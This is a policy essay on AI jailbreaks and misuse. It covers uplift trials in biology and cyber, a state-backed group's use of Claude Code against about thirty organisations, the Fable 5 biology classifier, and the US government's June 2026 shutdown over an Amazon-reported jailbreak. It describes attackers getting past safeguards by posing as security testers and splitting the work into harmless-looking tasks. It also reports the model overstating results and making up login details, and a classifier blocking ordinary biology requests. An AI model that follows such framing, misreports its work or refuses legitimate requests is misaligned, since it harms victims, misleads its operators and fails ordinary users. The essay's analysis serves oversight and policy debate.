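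Trials with novices may also test the wrong people. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. Someone with laboratory skills can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and does not have to learn from YouTube how to keep cells alive. Anthropic is also worried about experts. In explaining the restrictions on Fable 5, it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to the most capable models could speed up.

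The strongest claim about a recent model comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which says the company's assessments show that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not get elsewhere. If this is right, the timing of Amodei's 2023 forecast was roughly correct. The large laboratory trials that found little uplift used models about a year older, so they don't contradict Anthropic's claim. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no laboratory trial of similar size has used models as strong as Fable 5.

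Alexander is less worried about biology in the near term. In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he points out that the median number of deaths in known bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI would probably make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that the first few deaths would bring a drastic response from governments. He accepts that the argument could fail if attempts are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that no small attack comes first. That is a serious weakness, because the argument depends on small attacks to provide a warning, and such attacks hardly ever happen.

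### Cyber: the model can do the work

Hacking doesn't require laboratory work, the step that gave novices the most trouble in biology, and a model that can operate a computer can carry out much of an attack itself.

The main trial with human participants found little uplift, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, and about half of them had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The differences in completion rates were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills. Almost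 nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Safeguards slowed the participants down more than they stopped them. Half of those with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The trial also measured what people could do with a model's help, which matters less once the model can do most of the job itself. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, the strongest US models completed most of the simulated network attack.

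At least one case of real misuse is well documented. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got past the safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions.

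A small number of the break-ins succeeded, and the attackers stole data. The model also overstated its results and sometimes made up login details, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities. It did not name the victims or estimate the cost of the damage. Almost all public information about the break-ins comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. It is also unclear how much a capable state group would have achieved without the model.

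The case fits parts of both Amodei's position and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The jailbreak gave the attackers a tool that could carry out most of an espionage operation, which is far more than embarrassing text. But they succeeded because an attack and a security test can look identical to the model, as a phishing email and a marketing email can. Account monitoring exposed them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring far easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together.

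The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a model can do with its refusals turned down, but it involved no jailbreak, so it doesn't show what a malicious user can get by jailbreaking one. Apart from individual disclosures, outsiders have no good way to count attacks that involved a jailbroken model. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity online.

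Safeguards against hacking are harder to design because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A security team has to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does, and a model that refuses to look for them leaves the team worse off. AISI notes that misuse may be easier to block without hurting legitimate users when the capability has few benign uses. Few people ever need help with a dangerous virus, so a developer can be much stricter there, provided its classifier can distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

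### The price of blocking biology

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's classifier could not separate dangerous biology requests from harmless ones well enough, so the company deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology requests. The system passed requests it detected as biology to the less capable Opus 5, including questions about symptoms or school assignments. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2024 that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping bioterrorists, and at launch Fable 5 came close to doing so.

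Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stopped. This may still be justified if the one request could contribute to a pandemic, but the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

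Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It released the model for other uses and meanwhile rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts. In August it announced that the revised classifier had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and basic biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not say in the announcement how many it misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower version is easier to get past.

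Researchers still bear much of the burden. Fable 5 continues to hand over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of this work inherently looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic plans to give vetted scientists access through separate programmes, one of which already offers them other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Vetting gives the company some of the context missing from the text of a request, though a verified biologist can also have bad intentions.

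## How have governments acted on evidence of jailbreaks?

Anthropic decided for itself how many ordinary biology requests to block. In cybersecurity, however, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026 because of one reported jailbreak. Governments had previously used evidence of jailbreaks in much milder ways.

### Definitions, codes and comparisons

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". It covered large general-purpose models that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Models qualified even if their developers had added safeguards to keep users from those abilities.

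Officials therefore did not have to show that anyone had jailbroken a model, and a developer could not escape the category by promising strong safeguards. The drawback was that good safeguards did not count in a developer's favor. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 gives companies credit for safeguards. Companies that sign its safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". When signatories judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk stops being acceptable, they must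 act, and may have to restrict or recall the model.

Under the code, the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, so a jailbreak is not in itself a breach. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the disclosure rules, and not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

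In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, used jailbreaks to compare models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four from US companies. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

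The gap is large, but CAISI may not have tested the models under equal conditions. It ran model weights on its own computers instead of using the vendors' services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That is possible only for open-weight models. Three of the four US models (all but gpt-oss) are closed, so the testers presumably reached them through a service, where safeguards outside the model could have blocked some requests. The comparison is useful to a business that plans to run DeepSeek's weights itself, but it does not isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse.

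The model that complies most often is not necessarily the most dangerous, because it may be less able to help an attacker. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's models complied more often than the US models, but the best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access of up to 30 days. The section on advanced models states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. The order gave officials no guidance on responding to jailbreaks.

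A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5. Only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details.

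The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

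WIRED reported on 17 June that officials wanted safeguards that could not be circumvented, but no developer claims to have them. Anthropic had said when it launched Fable that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a scientist at NIST, which is part of the department that issued the directive, that same month published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government can still reasonably demand that finding such a prompt be slow and expensive.

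The government eventually accepted less than it had asked for. On 26 June it let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the administration's AI policy, criticised the company in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the public model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw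 the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Sacks was relaying conversations with people inside and outside the government, but other accounts are consistent with his. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. An official said the administration did not treat other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

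Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

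The argument about halting all releases is persuasive if any narrow jailbreak is enough to trigger a halt, since testers have found one in practically every model. Officials had reason to know that this was true of Fable too. According to CNAS, its model card disclosed that the UK's AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. If the trigger is instead a jailbreak that unlocks abilities no other model has, far fewer models would fail, and the dispute depends on what Amazon found.

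Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the technique amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in code, some of them publicly known and the others planted by the researchers. She argues that this is not a bypass, because security teams need such help every day, and that blocking it would only make the model less useful for defence.

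Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, which made this reading hard to check. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their knowledge of other models is useful evidence, but Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues supporting the letter had not yet read Amazon's findings. Kahn also points out that officials might worry about an apparently harmless request because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

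Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns as saying that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", code showing that an attacker can exploit a flaw. Security teams also write proofs of concept to understand a flaw and check that a repair works. Moussouris described the output as scripts for testing repairs, which may well be the same code.

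Anthropic later confirmed that Fable had produced one such demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could produce the same one, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If these results are right, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but Amazon or the government could have checked this specific claim.

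Officials had stronger evidence about the model's abilities than about the jailbreak. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. The discovery of a way around those safeguards within two days of launch was a reason to investigate quickly, but a much weaker reason to shut out every foreign user, including allied defenders who could have used the model to repair their software.

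The government's motive is harder to judge because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports stricter rules for AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to the company raised "serious questions" (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Warner wanted Congress to set up a process for testing and approving advanced models under consistent standards. An unnamed person told Axios that the shutdown already amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk defying the White House. The order signed ten days earlier had stopped short of authorising a similar regime.

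### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to get the controls lifted. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable passes each blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

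The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted a drawback of this kind. Sacks was right, though, that the company could do something about the jailbreak, since it did so in under three weeks.

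Even before this change, Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A jailbreak that reaches only this margin produces material the company would have allowed if it could reliably recognise it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within the margin.

This is a little too generous, given the list of blocked uses that Anthropic published after Fable's return. Fixing simple flaws counts as benign on that list, and finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk. But developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic means to block high-risk uses whether or not another model could do the same. The safeguards therefore failed by the company's own rules, at least in the one exploit demonstration, even if the failure gave attackers nothing new.

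### Attempts at a common yardstick

Nobody had an agreed way to say how bad the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one for hacking with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

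- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon, but they cannot lower it. This limits a company's freedom to play down a bad result, but only partly, because the score for capability gain is a matter of judgment and a zero ends the calculation at CJS-0.

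Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have scored as a serious case. One that finds it today scores CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

By this logic, Amazon's jailbreak would rate at or near the bottom of the scale, provided Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but the low rating matches what Anthropic had been saying since 12 June, and an interested party wrote the rule. The same jailbreak also scores lower as other models get better at hacking, even though more people can then do the harm. Özcan and colleagues had raised this objection to comparing new open models with existing ones.

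Resilient Cyber welcomes the scale as a starting point but doubts that companies can credibly grade jailbreaks of their own models, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it. It also objects that the four axes leave out where the model is running, since the same jailbreak matters far more in a system that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The software security scoring system that inspired Anthropic's had a similar problem because it rates a flaw's severity regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on those scores. Resilient Cyber's author helped found a rival scoring project, so this criticism also comes from an interested party. Evidence of adoption beyond the companies drafting the scale is hard to find.

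Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, the think tank CNAS proposed that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. The agencies would then choose a response proportionate to the danger, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. In June, this process would have settled the main factual question, whether other models could do the same, before anyone issued a directive. CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak keeps working during long tasks in which the model acts on its own, which Anthropic's scale does not score separately. Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, but its draft does not propose a level at which a government should withdraw a model.

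Either system depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers lack effective channels for doing so. Anthropic has opened a programme for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, and has promised to tell the government quickly about significant ones.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July with its leaderboard, grades a model's defences as a whole rather than a single jailbreak. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types reliably produces usable help with hacking or with weapons capable of mass casualties. Timm and colleagues stress that passing does not mean a model is secure. Attackers can readily jailbreak a model that fails, in ways its developer could have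 prevented with publicly described defences that competitors already use.

FAR.AI's tests look only for universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one like Amazon's would not make a model fail. Fable 5, the model the government had shut down, passed those tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stayed on the market, failed. FAR.AI tested Fable in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result does not show how strong the safeguards were in June. But two older models that the government had also left on the market, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, passed the same tests, so several companies could already meet the standard.
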